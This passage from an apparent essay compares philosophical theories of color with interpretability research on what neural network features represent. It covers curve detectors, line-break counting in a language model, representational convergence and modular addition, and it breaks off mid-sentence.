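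Stoplights and glasses of beer also look colored, although their reflectance has little to do with it. To include them, Byrne and Hilbert replace reflectance with *productance*, which is the light that leaves an object, by reflection, emission or transmission, as a proportion of the light that falls on it. If a surface reflects a fraction $r$ of the light at some wavelength and emits an amount $e$ of its own, its productance under illumination of intensity $i$ is

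$$\frac{ri + e}{i}$$

A lamp with $r = 0.5$ and $e = 30$ has a productance of 3.5 relative to an illumination of 10, and 1 relative to an illumination of 60. It has both properties whichever light is shining on it. Lieven Decock and Jaap van Brakel objected that the lamp then has no single color. Byrne and Hilbert accept this and say that surfaces have many colors.

### Why orange looks mixed

Hardin's best-known objection to physicalism concerns the unique hues. If orange and yellow are types of reflectance, something about those types should explain why every orange looks mixed while one yellow looks pure, but nothing obvious does. The reflectance curve of an orange object is not a blend of a red object's curve and a yellow object's curve in any physical sense. Purple also looks more like blue than like green, but typical reflectance curves for the three colors do not show this similarity.

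Byrne and Hilbert reply that the structure comes from the way vision represents reflectances. They compare hues to rectangles. Someone who knows that one rectangle's height is 25 percent of the sum of its height and width, and that another's is 20 percent, can work out which is thinner, but could not do so from the rectangles' names alone. They propose that vision similarly represents objects as having proportions of four *hue magnitudes*, R, Y, G and B. An orange object appears to have roughly equal shares of R and Y, and a unique yellow object appears to have only Y. Purple resembles blue because objects of both colors appear to have a good share of B.

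This helps the physicalist only if the hue magnitudes are physical. For example, let $L$, $M$ and $S$ measure how strongly the light reflected from an object would stimulate each type of cone under even illumination. The object has some R if $L - M$ is positive and some G if it is negative. It has some Y if $(L + M) - S$ is positive and some B if it is negative. The further the difference is from zero, the more of the magnitude the object has.

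| | $L$ | $M$ | $S$ | Hue magnitudes | Proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 50 | 20 | 50 | R = 30, Y = 20 | 60% R, 40% Y |
| Purple | 50 | 20 | 95 | R = 30, B = 25 | 55% R, 45% B |
| Unique yellow | 40 | 40 | 30 | Y = 50 | 100% Y |

The numbers here are invented. The formulas can't be right as they stand, because the cone-opponent axes do not line up with the unique hues. Byrne and Hilbert say they meant the formulas only to show what kind of property a hue magnitude might be.

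The difficulty remains if we use people's hue judgments instead of cone responses. Broackes (2003), in *Do opponent process theories help physicalism about color?*, considers measuring greenness by the amount of red light needed to cancel it. By this measure, a yellowish green light at 525 nanometers is greener than a unique green light at 498 nanometers. A theorist could still adopt the measure, but it would no longer be clear that it measured how green people ordinarily judge things to look.

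In another commentary, Adam Pautz argued that no physical property outside the body could be a hue magnitude. Equal differences in $(L + M) - S$ do not correspond to equal differences in how yellow people judge things to be. A theorist can add coefficients and exponents until the numbers agree, but Pautz pointed out that these operations apply to numbers and not to properties, so squaring the number that labels a property does not produce a new physical property.

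Pautz also objected to explaining the mixed look of orange through facts about representation. When people call a shade reddish-yellow, they seem to mean something about the color itself, not something complicated about perceivers. Byrne and Hilbert give the good answer that being orange just is having R and Y in roughly equal proportion, which makes no mention of perceivers. On the physical side, they reply that Pautz confuses properties with the way vision represents them. Four degrees Fahrenheit is twice two degrees on the scale, but it makes no sense to say that one temperature is twice the other, and temperatures are still physical. This answers the objection about proportions, but not the one about unequal steps. Equal steps on the Fahrenheit scale correspond to equal steps in a physical quantity, whereas equal steps in yellowness have so far been tied only to people's judgments.

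Hardin replied that the hue magnitudes only sound independent of the observer. The balance between opponent systems differs from person to person and shifts with the brightness, size and duration of the stimulus. Researchers can test how accurately people judge length because they can measure length independently. They have no instrument for measuring R, so Hardin thought it was nonsense to ask how accurately people judge it. Byrne and Hilbert reply that hue magnitudes are types of reflectance, which objects would have even if there were no perceivers. This makes their view consistent, but it does not help researchers identify those types.

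Both sides assumed that the four unique hues organize the rest of color appearance. Wayne Wright argued against this in 2019, according to the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997). If he is right, Hardin's objection is much weaker, but we also lose the reason for proposing exactly four hue magnitudes.

### Whose unique green is correct?

In 1968, Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people to find unique green among lights of a single wavelength. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometers. This is a wide range, since a light 15 nanometers to either side of a person's unique green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. Hardin asked readers to imagine choosing the unique green from a scatter of green and blue-green chips, while a colleague with equally normal vision chooses a different one. He thought that only a convention could settle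 which chip is unique green.

Byrne and Hilbert think that each chip either is or is not unique green, regardless of what anyone decides. It follows that many people misperceive exact shades, although they still see green things as green. Byrne and Hilbert do not find this alarming. In a fairly common eye condition called aniseikonia, the two eyes form images of different sizes. People with it misjudge whether a surface is facing them squarely, but nobody concludes from this that surfaces have no orientation.

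They admit that unique green, unlike orientation, has no independent test. They therefore accept that nobody can know some facts about color, such as whether a particular chip is unique green. They argue that this need not cast doubt on whether any chip is unique green, since detectives can be sure that someone murdered Professor Plum without knowing who did it.

Hardin compared the unknowable facts to the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. When an experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, physicists could have said that the motion was unknowable, but they gave up the ether instead. Byrne and Hilbert answer that the ether theory made a prediction that failed, while no experiment has contradicted the claim that some things are unique green. They are right about the difference, but it does little to support their view, because it is hard to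 see what experiment could contradict that claim.

Jonathan Cohen criticizes the murder analogy. A knife in Plum's back is good evidence of a murderer, even if nobody has identified a suspect. There is no similar evidence of a hidden standard for unique green, and centuries of failure to find one suggest that it doesn't exist. Byrne and Hilbert respond with a row of green chips that runs from slightly bluish to slightly yellowish. If neighboring chips differ by little enough, the row probably contains one that is neither bluish nor yellowish. However, each viewer will find that chip at a different place in the row, so the argument gives a reason to think that there is a unique green for each viewer, but not one for everybody.

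The disagreement may also matter less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Mohan Matthen that opponent processing makes colors easier to tell apart but does not carry information about the world. If so, differences in where people place the unique hues would have no bearing on what objects are like, much as two coordinate systems can give different numbers for the same point.

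### Colors as dispositions and relations

Cohen holds that both viewers are right. A chip can be unique green for one person in one set of circumstances and bluish green for another, just as grass can be food for cows and not for people. On this *relational* view, objects really are colored, but the property they have is green for a given perceiver in given circumstances, not plain green. The view's main advantage is that nobody has to decide which group of observers sees colors correctly.

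It grew out of *dispositionalism*, a view associated with the philosopher John Locke, on which being yellow is being disposed to look yellow to normal people in normal conditions. Mark Johnston gave an influential defense of it in 1992. He listed five beliefs that are central to the concept of a color such as canary yellow:

- Some of the things we take to be canary yellow, such as certain canaries, really are.
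- A thing's being canary yellow sometimes explains why it looks that way.
- Canary yellow has a fixed place among the other colors, closer to some and farther from others.
- We can find out that something is canary yellow by looking at it.
- Looking at it fully reveals what canary yellow is.

Johnston argued that no property makes all five beliefs true. Dispositions come closest because they can make all but the last true, and Johnston thought it was worth giving up that belief to keep the view that objects are colored.

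The dispositionalist account of color may be circular. If being red is being disposed to look red, and looking red is looking as though one is red, then red things are disposed to look as though they are disposed to look red, and so on. Dispositionalists have several ways of avoiding this regress. Byrne and Hilbert think the deeper problem is a lack of motivation. Square things are disposed to look square, but nobody concludes that squareness is a disposition to look square, so they ask why color should be treated differently. Cohen's argument from variation is a good answer, because nothing can settle a dispute about unique green the way a ruler can settle a dispute about whether something is square.

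The relational view also has problems. It makes color illusions very rare, because almost any color an object appears to have is one it does have for someone in some circumstances. Byrne and Hilbert also describe a monkey that eats a tasty crimson fruit, sees another of the same shade and reaches for it. The obvious explanation is that the second fruit looked the same color as the first. But if the monkey saw the fruits in slightly different circumstances, each looked crimson relative to its own circumstances, and on the relational view these are different properties. A relationalist can reply that the two properties are similar enough to explain why the monkey reached, but this explanation is less direct.

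### Simple colors, no colors and colorful seeing

*Primitivists*, such as John Campbell and Keith Allen, hold that colors are simple properties of objects that can't be reduced to reflectances or dispositions. This fits how color looks, since the yellow of a lemon seems to lie entirely on the lemon, without any hidden structure or reference to a viewer. The main objection is that light and the microscopic structure of the lemon's surface already explain why people see yellow, so the simple property seems to add nothing to the explanation.

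Primitivists reply that explanations at different levels can both be correct. Water pours because it is liquid, and a molecular explanation does not make that false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the molecular explanation also shows why liquids behave as they do, while there is no parallel explanation of how reflectances give rise to simple colors. Species also differ in the colors they see, which is another difficulty for primitivism. Allen answers that an object can have many colors at once, with different species seeing different ones.

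*Eliminativists* often agree with primitivists about what colors would have to be, but conclude that no object has them. Hardin is the best-known modern defender of this view. The view handles variation easily, because if nothing is unique green, there is no question of who sees it correctly. Palmer's version, on which color belongs to experiences instead of objects, is harder to defend, because brain events don't have the right colors and there is little reason to believe in red mental objects. Byrne and Hilbert think eliminativists should say that nothing at all is colored, just as people who don't believe in witches should say that nobody is a witch.

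The usual argument for eliminativism is that colors play no part in causing color experiences. Byrne and Hilbert object that reflectances do help cause these experiences, so the argument assumes that colors are not reflectances. They also find it mysterious that so many animals would have evolved to represent properties that nothing has. *Fictionalists*, who think that people should go on talking as if objects were colored, have a partial answer. If ripe and unripe fruit reliably look different, an animal can pick the ripe fruit even if neither has the color it appears to have, so systematic errors about color can be as useful as accurate perception.

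Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that colors are properties of perceptual processes involving objects, brains and mental states together, rather than of objects or minds alone. On her view, to see a color is to see an object "in a colourful way", much as to walk briskly is to walk in a certain way. She and Frederick Kingdom support this with research on color vision, which they think fits poorly with the idea that its function is to detect colors. Variation between perceivers is not a problem for the view, because two people can see the same color chip in different ways without either being mistaken. However, redness looks like a property of the tomato, not of anyone's seeing, and Chirimuuta has to explain this appearance without conceding to the eliminativist that it is an illusion.

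### Akins on the purpose of the senses

Most of these views assume that color experience represents a property of objects, accurately or not. Akins (1996) argues in *Of sensory systems and the “aboutness” of mental states* that senses may serve an organism's needs without representing any objective property of the world. Her main example is the sense of temperature.

The skin contains separate receptors for warmth and cold. If their purpose is to measure temperature, they do it badly:

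- The number of receptors varies from one part of the body to another, so the same temperature produces different signals in different places.
- A receptor responds most strongly at one temperature and less strongly on either side of it, so two different temperatures can produce the same response.
- Receptors respond to changes as well as to steady temperatures. Tepid water feels colder to a hand that has been in warm water than to a hand that has been in cold water.

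These would be defects in a thermometer, but they make sense in a system that protects the body. Some tissues are more easily damaged than others, and rapid heating can require a response before the skin is dangerously hot. Akins calls such a system *narcissistic* because its signals depend on what a stimulus means for the organism rather than on the stimulus's own properties. She suggests that the signals from many senses may not be about anything in the usual way.

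One reply is that the signals might represent how a patch of skin is affected by whatever is touching it. This is a real state of affairs, though not the one that the word "temperature" suggests. On this view, the signals have content. The view gives less support to the idea that the senses detect independent features of the environment, since the only way to say exactly what a signal represents may be to describe what makes the receptor respond. Akins also faces a difficulty, because she has to explain how people perceive stable objects with temperatures of their own using signals that do not represent temperature.

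Her argument differs from eliminativism, which holds that color experience represents the world wrongly. If the purpose of thermoreceptors is not to measure temperature, their different responses in two hands in the same water are not errors. Akins and Martin Hahn later argued similarly that vision uses wavelength information, especially contrasts, for many purposes besides seeing which colors things have.

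### Color views and readings of features

Each position in the color debate suggests a different account of what a feature in a neural network might stand for.

| Position on color | Parallel claim about a feature | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | It stands for a real property, perhaps one of interest only to this kind of network | Detector |
| Primitivism | It stands for a real property that cannot be reduced to others | Detector |
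| Dispositional and relational views | It stands for a real property that consists in having a certain effect on the network | Between detector and construction |
| Eliminativism and fictionalism | It stands for a property that nothing has, but representing it is useful | Construction |
| Chirimuuta's view | It is a way of processing inputs and not a property of them | Construction |
| Akins's argument | It serves the task without reporting an external property | Construction, or skeptical if it has no definite content |

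On the physicalist view, a feature could track a set of inputs that only the network groups together, just as red things have reflectances that seem to a physicist to have little in common. Failing to find a natural description of what a feature responds to would therefore not prove that it tracks nothing.

The two confusions that Byrne and Hilbert identify apply almost unchanged to features. A direction that represents red is not red, and activations that form a circle do not show that what they represent is circular. A researcher may need an SAE with a particular sparsity penalty to find a feature, but this alone does not make the feature a product of the SAE. The thermostat comparison needs care here, because a thermostat does not create the temperature it detects, whereas an SAE can produce directions that the network does not use.

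The skeptical reading does not closely match any of the color views. Eliminativists deny that tomatoes are red, but they don't deny that people have color experiences. A skeptic about a feature may doubt that the network contains any such unit. That doubt is more like the doubt about Hering's red-green process, which psychologists described in detail but physiologists have not clearly found.

A larger mismatch is that the color debate concerns how things appear to a perceiver, whereas features are parts of internal processing that an analyst has picked out. Byrne and Hilbert say explicitly that they mean the content of a person's experience. An early stage of vision could represent edges and blobs without the world appearing that way to the person. In this respect, a feature is more like a cone-opponent signal than the look of a tomato. A cell could track a type of reflectance even if the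 eliminativists were right that nothing is colored, and tomatoes could be red without any single cell tracking redness.

The analyst also has to supply the label for a direction in a language model. Anyone with normal color vision knows which appearance philosophers mean when they ask whether tomatoes are red. A direction has no such shared starting point, so a dispute about what it stands for may turn out to be about a badly chosen name. However, researchers can choose a network's inputs, change its activations directly and repeat the test as often as they like, so they can check a label in ways that nobody can for unique green.

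## The case that features detect properties of the world

The best-supported features track quantities that researchers can measure without looking inside the network. For example, researchers can draw a curve of a known size or count the characters in a line of text, then check whether the network's activations vary with that quantity. They have no such independent test for unique green, the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish.

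*The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a current version of the detector reading. It starts from the fact that training data come from the world, whether they are Reddit posts or a simulation of a moving car. The world's structure leaves statistical traces in the data. For example, neighboring months appear in similar contexts. A network has to model an enormous amount of data with a limited number of parameters, and Goodfire argues that this forces it to develop an internal structure that mirrors the world's.

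Elhage and colleagues assumed something similar when they defined features in 2022. Under their definition, the input already has its properties, and the size of the network determines which of them get their own neuron.

This is a good reason to expect some match between networks and the world. But a network only has to capture what helps it predict its data, and some regularities in data come from how people write or take photographs. Support for the view therefore depends heavily on individual cases.

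### Curve detectors

The classic case is a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Nothing in this image classifier's training mentioned curves. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together the ten span nearly all orientations. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves:

1. When researchers generated images to excite one of the neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves.
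2. The photographs that excited it most contained curves at the expected orientation.
3. It responded to drawn curves near that orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When researchers rotated a photograph that excited it, its response gradually faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond.
5. The weights leading into it amount to a method for finding curves. For example, it receives strong positive weights from simpler curve neurons at points along the path of the curve.
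6. The neurons that it feeds in the next layer respond to shapes that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. When researchers set the weights by hand to carry out the same method, the result behaved much like the original.

Photographs alone could mislead about what a neuron detects. Many of the photographs that most excited the neuron studied in *Curve Detectors* show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Researchers multiplied the previous layer's activations by the weights leading to the neuron to see what contributed to each response, and found that the curves were responsible. Generated images avoid the problem because everything in them is there to raise the neuron's response. However, they show only what excites a neuron most, and it could still respond weakly to something unrelated.

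The neuron fired in 11 percent of cases, much more often weakly than strongly. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. The strongest responses were reliably to curves, but many of the weak ones were to photographs in which he had seen no curve. When researchers weighted each response by its strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total.

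*Curve Detectors* attributes much of the remainder to curves too subtle for Cammarata to notice, especially after he had looked at so many that he began to see afterimages of them. This may be right, but the evidence is a visualization of what excited the neuron. The visualization draws mainly on simpler curve and line neurons, so it might show curves even where the neuron had responded to noise.

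Drawings gave the best evidence of invariance. The neuron responded to a wide range of radii, and its response depended little on color or brightness. Some drawings raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations, so the neuron tracks curves less steadily than a good instrument would.

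None of the seven kinds of evidence comes from intervening on the neuron. The generated images show that curves make it fire, but not that its firing changes what the network does. Olah and colleagues' evidence that the network uses the neuron comes from its connections, and it is fairly strong because they could follow these in both directions. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, later reconstructed the whole curve-detection algorithm from the weights as an artificial network, which would have been difficult if the account of the connections were badly wrong.

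### Moving a car along a curve

Goodfire did intervene, in a much simpler setting. It used mountain car, a standard simulation in which a car in a valley must gain enough momentum to climb a hill. Goodfire trained a network to predict the next picture of the scene from the car's current state and a random choice to accelerate left or right. It then plotted the network's activations for pictures of the car in different places. The points formed a string, and neighboring points came from neighboring positions.

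Goodfire fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved the activations along it. In the network's predicted pictures, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill, so the later parts of the network use the position along the curve to place the car. Researchers more often steer a network by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which moves them in a straight line. Here, straight-line changes garbled the picture. When a line happened to cross another part of the string, the car jumped to the corresponding place.

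As a simplified example, suppose the activations for the car's positions lie on a semicircle, with the left end of the track at (−1, 0), the middle at (0, 1) and the right end at (1, 0). Moving the activations along the curve from one end to the other takes them through (0, 1), so the car passes the middle of the track. Moving them in a straight line takes them through (0, 0), which no picture produces, so the network has not learned what to do with that point.

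The result counters the worry that a network might represent a quantity without using it. But the setting is about as favorable as possible to the view that features detect properties of the world. The car's state consists of its position and momentum, and each picture shows the position directly, so the network had little else to represent.

### Counting characters

A language model has to work out some quantities that do not appear in its input. Much of its training text, such as source code and old emails, has lines of limited width, so the model has to predict where each line will end. It cannot see when a line is nearly full, as a person can, because it receives text as *tokens*. These are words or pieces of words identified by numbers, and the numbers do not indicate how long the pieces are. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how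 Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line endings.

In one example, lines hold up to 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 with the space, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, "tin" brings the line to only 46, and the model writes it on the same line.

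Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on an early layer accounted for 98.5 percent of the variation in the number of characters since the last line break. The probe uses a single direction, but the model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variance in those averages. Such a curve keeps the 150 counts distinguishable without requiring a very long straight line or a separate dimension for each count.

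Using a tool similar to an SAE, the researchers also found ten features that divide up this curve. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, and another at 45 to 65. The count can be recovered only from several features together, just as identifying a wavelength takes more than one type of cone.

The model then compares the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve. It does this using *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A close match therefore means the line is nearly full. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

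Later, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that do not. The researchers calculated such a boundary from average activations. Given one place where a line should break and one where it should not, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91 percent of the time.

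Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count by deleting the six dimensions that contain it. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced one count with another. If $h$ is the activation at the end of the 42-character line and $\mu_c$ is the average activation for a count of $c$, the altered activation is

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

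Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to affect whether the model started a new line. This is better evidence that a model uses its features than the wiring of the curve detectors, and it comes from a model that people used.

However, the model may have other ways to keep count. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing an idealized version of the curve from one layer of a language model had little effect on line breaking within the usual range of widths, but the error grew as the lines got wider. The researchers also trained one copy of the model on line breaking and another to arrange its activations in a helix. The copy trained on line breaking made smaller errors, averaging 4.6 characters against 7.3, but its activations fitted the helix hardly better than the original model's did over counts from 20 to 300. A network can evidently do this task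 well without following that curve closely.

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also miscount, which matters because a representation has to be able to be wrong. In git diffs, which show changes to code, the characters "@@" mark a place where it can make sense to start counting. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break now attended to the "@@" as well, and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

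Someone could deny that this is an error by saying that the curve represents the number of characters since the last line break or "@@". This is the disjunction problem again, but here the task gives a reason to reject the longer description. Training penalized the model for misplacing line breaks, and "@@" doesn't affect where they belong in ordinary prose.

### Whether the successes are typical

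These successes involve properties that researchers could vary and measure, namely the orientation of a curve, the position of the car and the number of characters in a line. They may reveal little about features with names like "deception", for which nobody has a comparable measure. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric approach is straightforward for known continuous variables and much harder for complex concepts. They also recommend studying tasks that a model does consistently well, because its mechanisms for them are likely to be clearer. That is sensible for making progress, but tasks chosen this way are a poor sample for judging how networks work in general.

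Researchers sometimes find features they were not looking for. Olah and colleagues were initially confused by a family of InceptionV1 neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other. The network seems to use these neurons to find the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. Nobody had predicted them, but they passed versions of the same seven tests as the curve detectors. Goodfire also reports finding a previously unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers as a curve inside a model of epigenetic data. If the biomarkers hold up, they would answer the objection better, because the quantity came from the network and not from a researcher's list.

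Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the character count with probes and made little progress. They had not known to separate the count from the line width, and they did not expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks. They learned what to look for from features they had found without choosing a quantity in advance, so the discovery did not come simply from looking for something familiar.

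Even so, the researchers could not tell what those features represented just by reading the text that activated them. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with known widths. This kind of test works only for measurable quantities, so the features it confirms would all involve such quantities, whether or not networks also track other things.

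Olah and colleagues wrote that thousands of hours of studying neurons had convinced them that most neurons, or other directions, are understandable. But a neuron can be understandable without anyone having shown that it tracks something. The successes prove that networks can learn to track external quantities that nobody trained them to report, but they do not show how often this happens.

### The argument from convergence

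Researchers can also compare whole networks without first picking a quantity. If networks with different designs and training data represent the same things in similar ways, the reason might be that their data came from the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, images and text are different records of the same events, like the shadows that prisoners see in Plato's allegory of the cave.

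Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on a range of tasks represented images more alike than the weaker ones did. They also compared vision models with language models, using images and captions from Wikipedia. Their score was

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of image-caption pairs. $N_A(i)$ contains the $k$ pairs whose images the vision model places closest to image $i$, and $N_B(i)$ contains the $k$ pairs whose captions the language model places closest to caption $i$. With 1,024 pairs and $k = 10$, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbors out of 10. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

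"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend to favor simple solutions.

They also offered a proof for an idealized world made up of separate events. Suppose a network learns which observations tend to occur close together. Huh and colleagues showed that networks of a certain kind will give two observations $a$ and $b$ a similarity of

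$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant. For example, if $a$ and $b$ each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.04, this is log 4, or about 1.4. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions. A network that learns from pictures will then arrive at the same similarities as one that learns from text.

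The eye does not meet this one-to-one condition, as metamers show. Neither do captions, because one caption can fit many pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write but hard to show in an image. They expect agreement to rise only as far as the information shared by pictures and text allows.

### Tests of convergence

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that similarity scores can rise as networks get larger, even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers score higher by chance on some measures, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that captions no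 longer matched their images, and recalculated the scores each time. They then rescaled the real scores so that a score typical of shuffled data counted as zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a measure based on the similarities among all inputs, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On neighbor overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart the inputs are.

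In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues also questioned the agreement about neighbors. With only 1,024 image-caption pairs to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. With millions, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. When they increased the number of candidates to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still had overlaps of at least 0.35 on the larger collections.

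When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 percent of candidates, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable regardless of the number of candidates. This suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. More detailed captions helped, but the improvement leveled off at 100 to 250 words. The researchers liken the models to animal species whose perceptual worlds only partly overlap. They also tested 55 language models and found that, on reasoning benchmarks, recent models did not continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision.

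*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond small neighborhoods. For each model, the researchers joined all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. Larger models shared more links between inputs, but the agreement weakened when the researchers also required the lengths of the links to match.

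The most recent reply is more favorable to Huh and colleagues. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies disagree partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. The ten nearest neighbors among 15 million candidates are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, so at least part of the drop Koepke and colleagues found reflects a finer comparison. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can reverse a trend when applied to the best match among many layers. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. They conclude that convergence on a large scale remains an open question. They were less impressed by the shared trees, since about 88 percent of the shared links simply joined an input to its nearest neighbor.

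The answer also depends on what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that almost any two networks can match on a limited set of inputs if the standard ignores enough linear differences. Networks with different widths and objectives generally cannot meet a standard that requires all distances to agree. The evidence supports agreement on broad categories between vision and language models, but not yet on finer distinctions.

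Closer agreement would still not show what the networks represent. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data align, but objects that events in the world are not representations, so representations cannot converge on them. This objection is partly about wording, since Huh and colleagues say they mean a representation of how events are distributed. Landau and Keren's more serious objection is that measures of alignment compare patterns of similarity and cannot show what any state is about. The results would look the same if models that learn from large datasets merely developed similar useful structures.

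These comparisons also involve no interventions, so they do not show that the networks use what they share. The similarity could also come from something other than the world, since the networks' training data overlap and, as Huh and colleagues note, researchers often set out to build systems that reason like humans. Similarly, people with normal color vision largely agree about which physically different lights look the same (metamers), because their eyes discard the same information.

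## The case that features are useful constructions

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, so it favors a match with the world only where the match helps. Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal character count is easy to understand, because a person who had to break lines of text at a fixed width would also count characters. But other networks reach correct answers through quantities that few people would think to compute.

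### Loop counters and levels of description

Ordinary programs often rely on quantities that aren't properties of their input or output. For example, a program that has to repeat a step ten times adds one to a counter after each pass and stops when the counter reaches ten. The program wouldn't work without the counter, and someone would have to find the loop to learn what the counter does. If a neural network contained a similar variable, researchers who name features by looking at the inputs that activate them most would probably miss it or mislabel it. Such a variable is hypothetical, but nothing about neural networks obviously rules it out.

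The quantities that researchers find also depend on how finely they describe a network. Suppose the earlier network, which names red cups, red plates, blue cups and blue plates, has seen only 20 pictures. A description with 20 features, one per picture, would account for all its answers by treating each one as memorized. The four-feature description sorts the pictures into four cases, one for each combination of color and shape. The two-feature description, color and shape, may give the true units of the computation. An SAE with enough directions could move toward the 20-feature description, because one direction per picture reconstructs every picture perfectly with a single active entry.

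Descriptions anywhere on the scale can be useful. If a network treats all red cups alike, a tester can check one red cup instead of hundreds. Language models probably just memorize facts such as celebrities' birth dates, so a feature for a single fact may be the right description there. But only true computational units would show how the network gets its answers, and the best evidence for those comes from small networks trained on arithmetic.

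### Adding numbers on a circle

On a clock face, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Modular addition does the same on a circle of any size $p$, by adding two numbers, dividing by $p$ and keeping the remainder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to do this with $p = 113$. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of its size or order.

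The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered those correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all of the others correctly, a delayed jump known as *grokking*. Before the jump, the network had gradually developed a general method for computing the answers. The jump came as training removed the memorized ones.

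The method represents each number $a$ by $\cos(2\pi k a/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi k a/p)$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. These two values place $a$ on a circle. The network combines the positions of $a$ and $b$ to get the position of $a+b$, then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the correct remainder. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores. For a clock face, with $p = 12$, $a = 9$ and $b = 5$, two frequencies give these results:

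| Possible answer $c$ | Score for $k=1$ | Score for $k=5$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With $k=1$ alone, the wrong answer 3 scores only 0.13 less than the right answer. Adding $k=5$ brings the right answer's total to 2 and reduces 3's total to 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 0 and 4, which both score 1, so the gap has grown from 0.13 to 1.

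The network with $p = 113$ relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95 percent of the variation in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies, performance fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These interventions are strong evidence that the network uses these quantities.

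They are strange quantities to use for addition. At frequency 14, the number 8 is right next to 0 on the circle, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full turn of 113. The number 1 is fourteen places away. The task rewards using some set of frequencies but doesn't determine which, and the choice seems to be partly luck. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simpler network in which each neuron ends up with a single frequency. It proves that the frequencies compete during training and that the random starting weights determine which one wins.

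### Revisions to the arithmetic

To get from the positions of $a$ and $b$ to the position of $a+b$, Nanda and colleagues thought that the network used the identity

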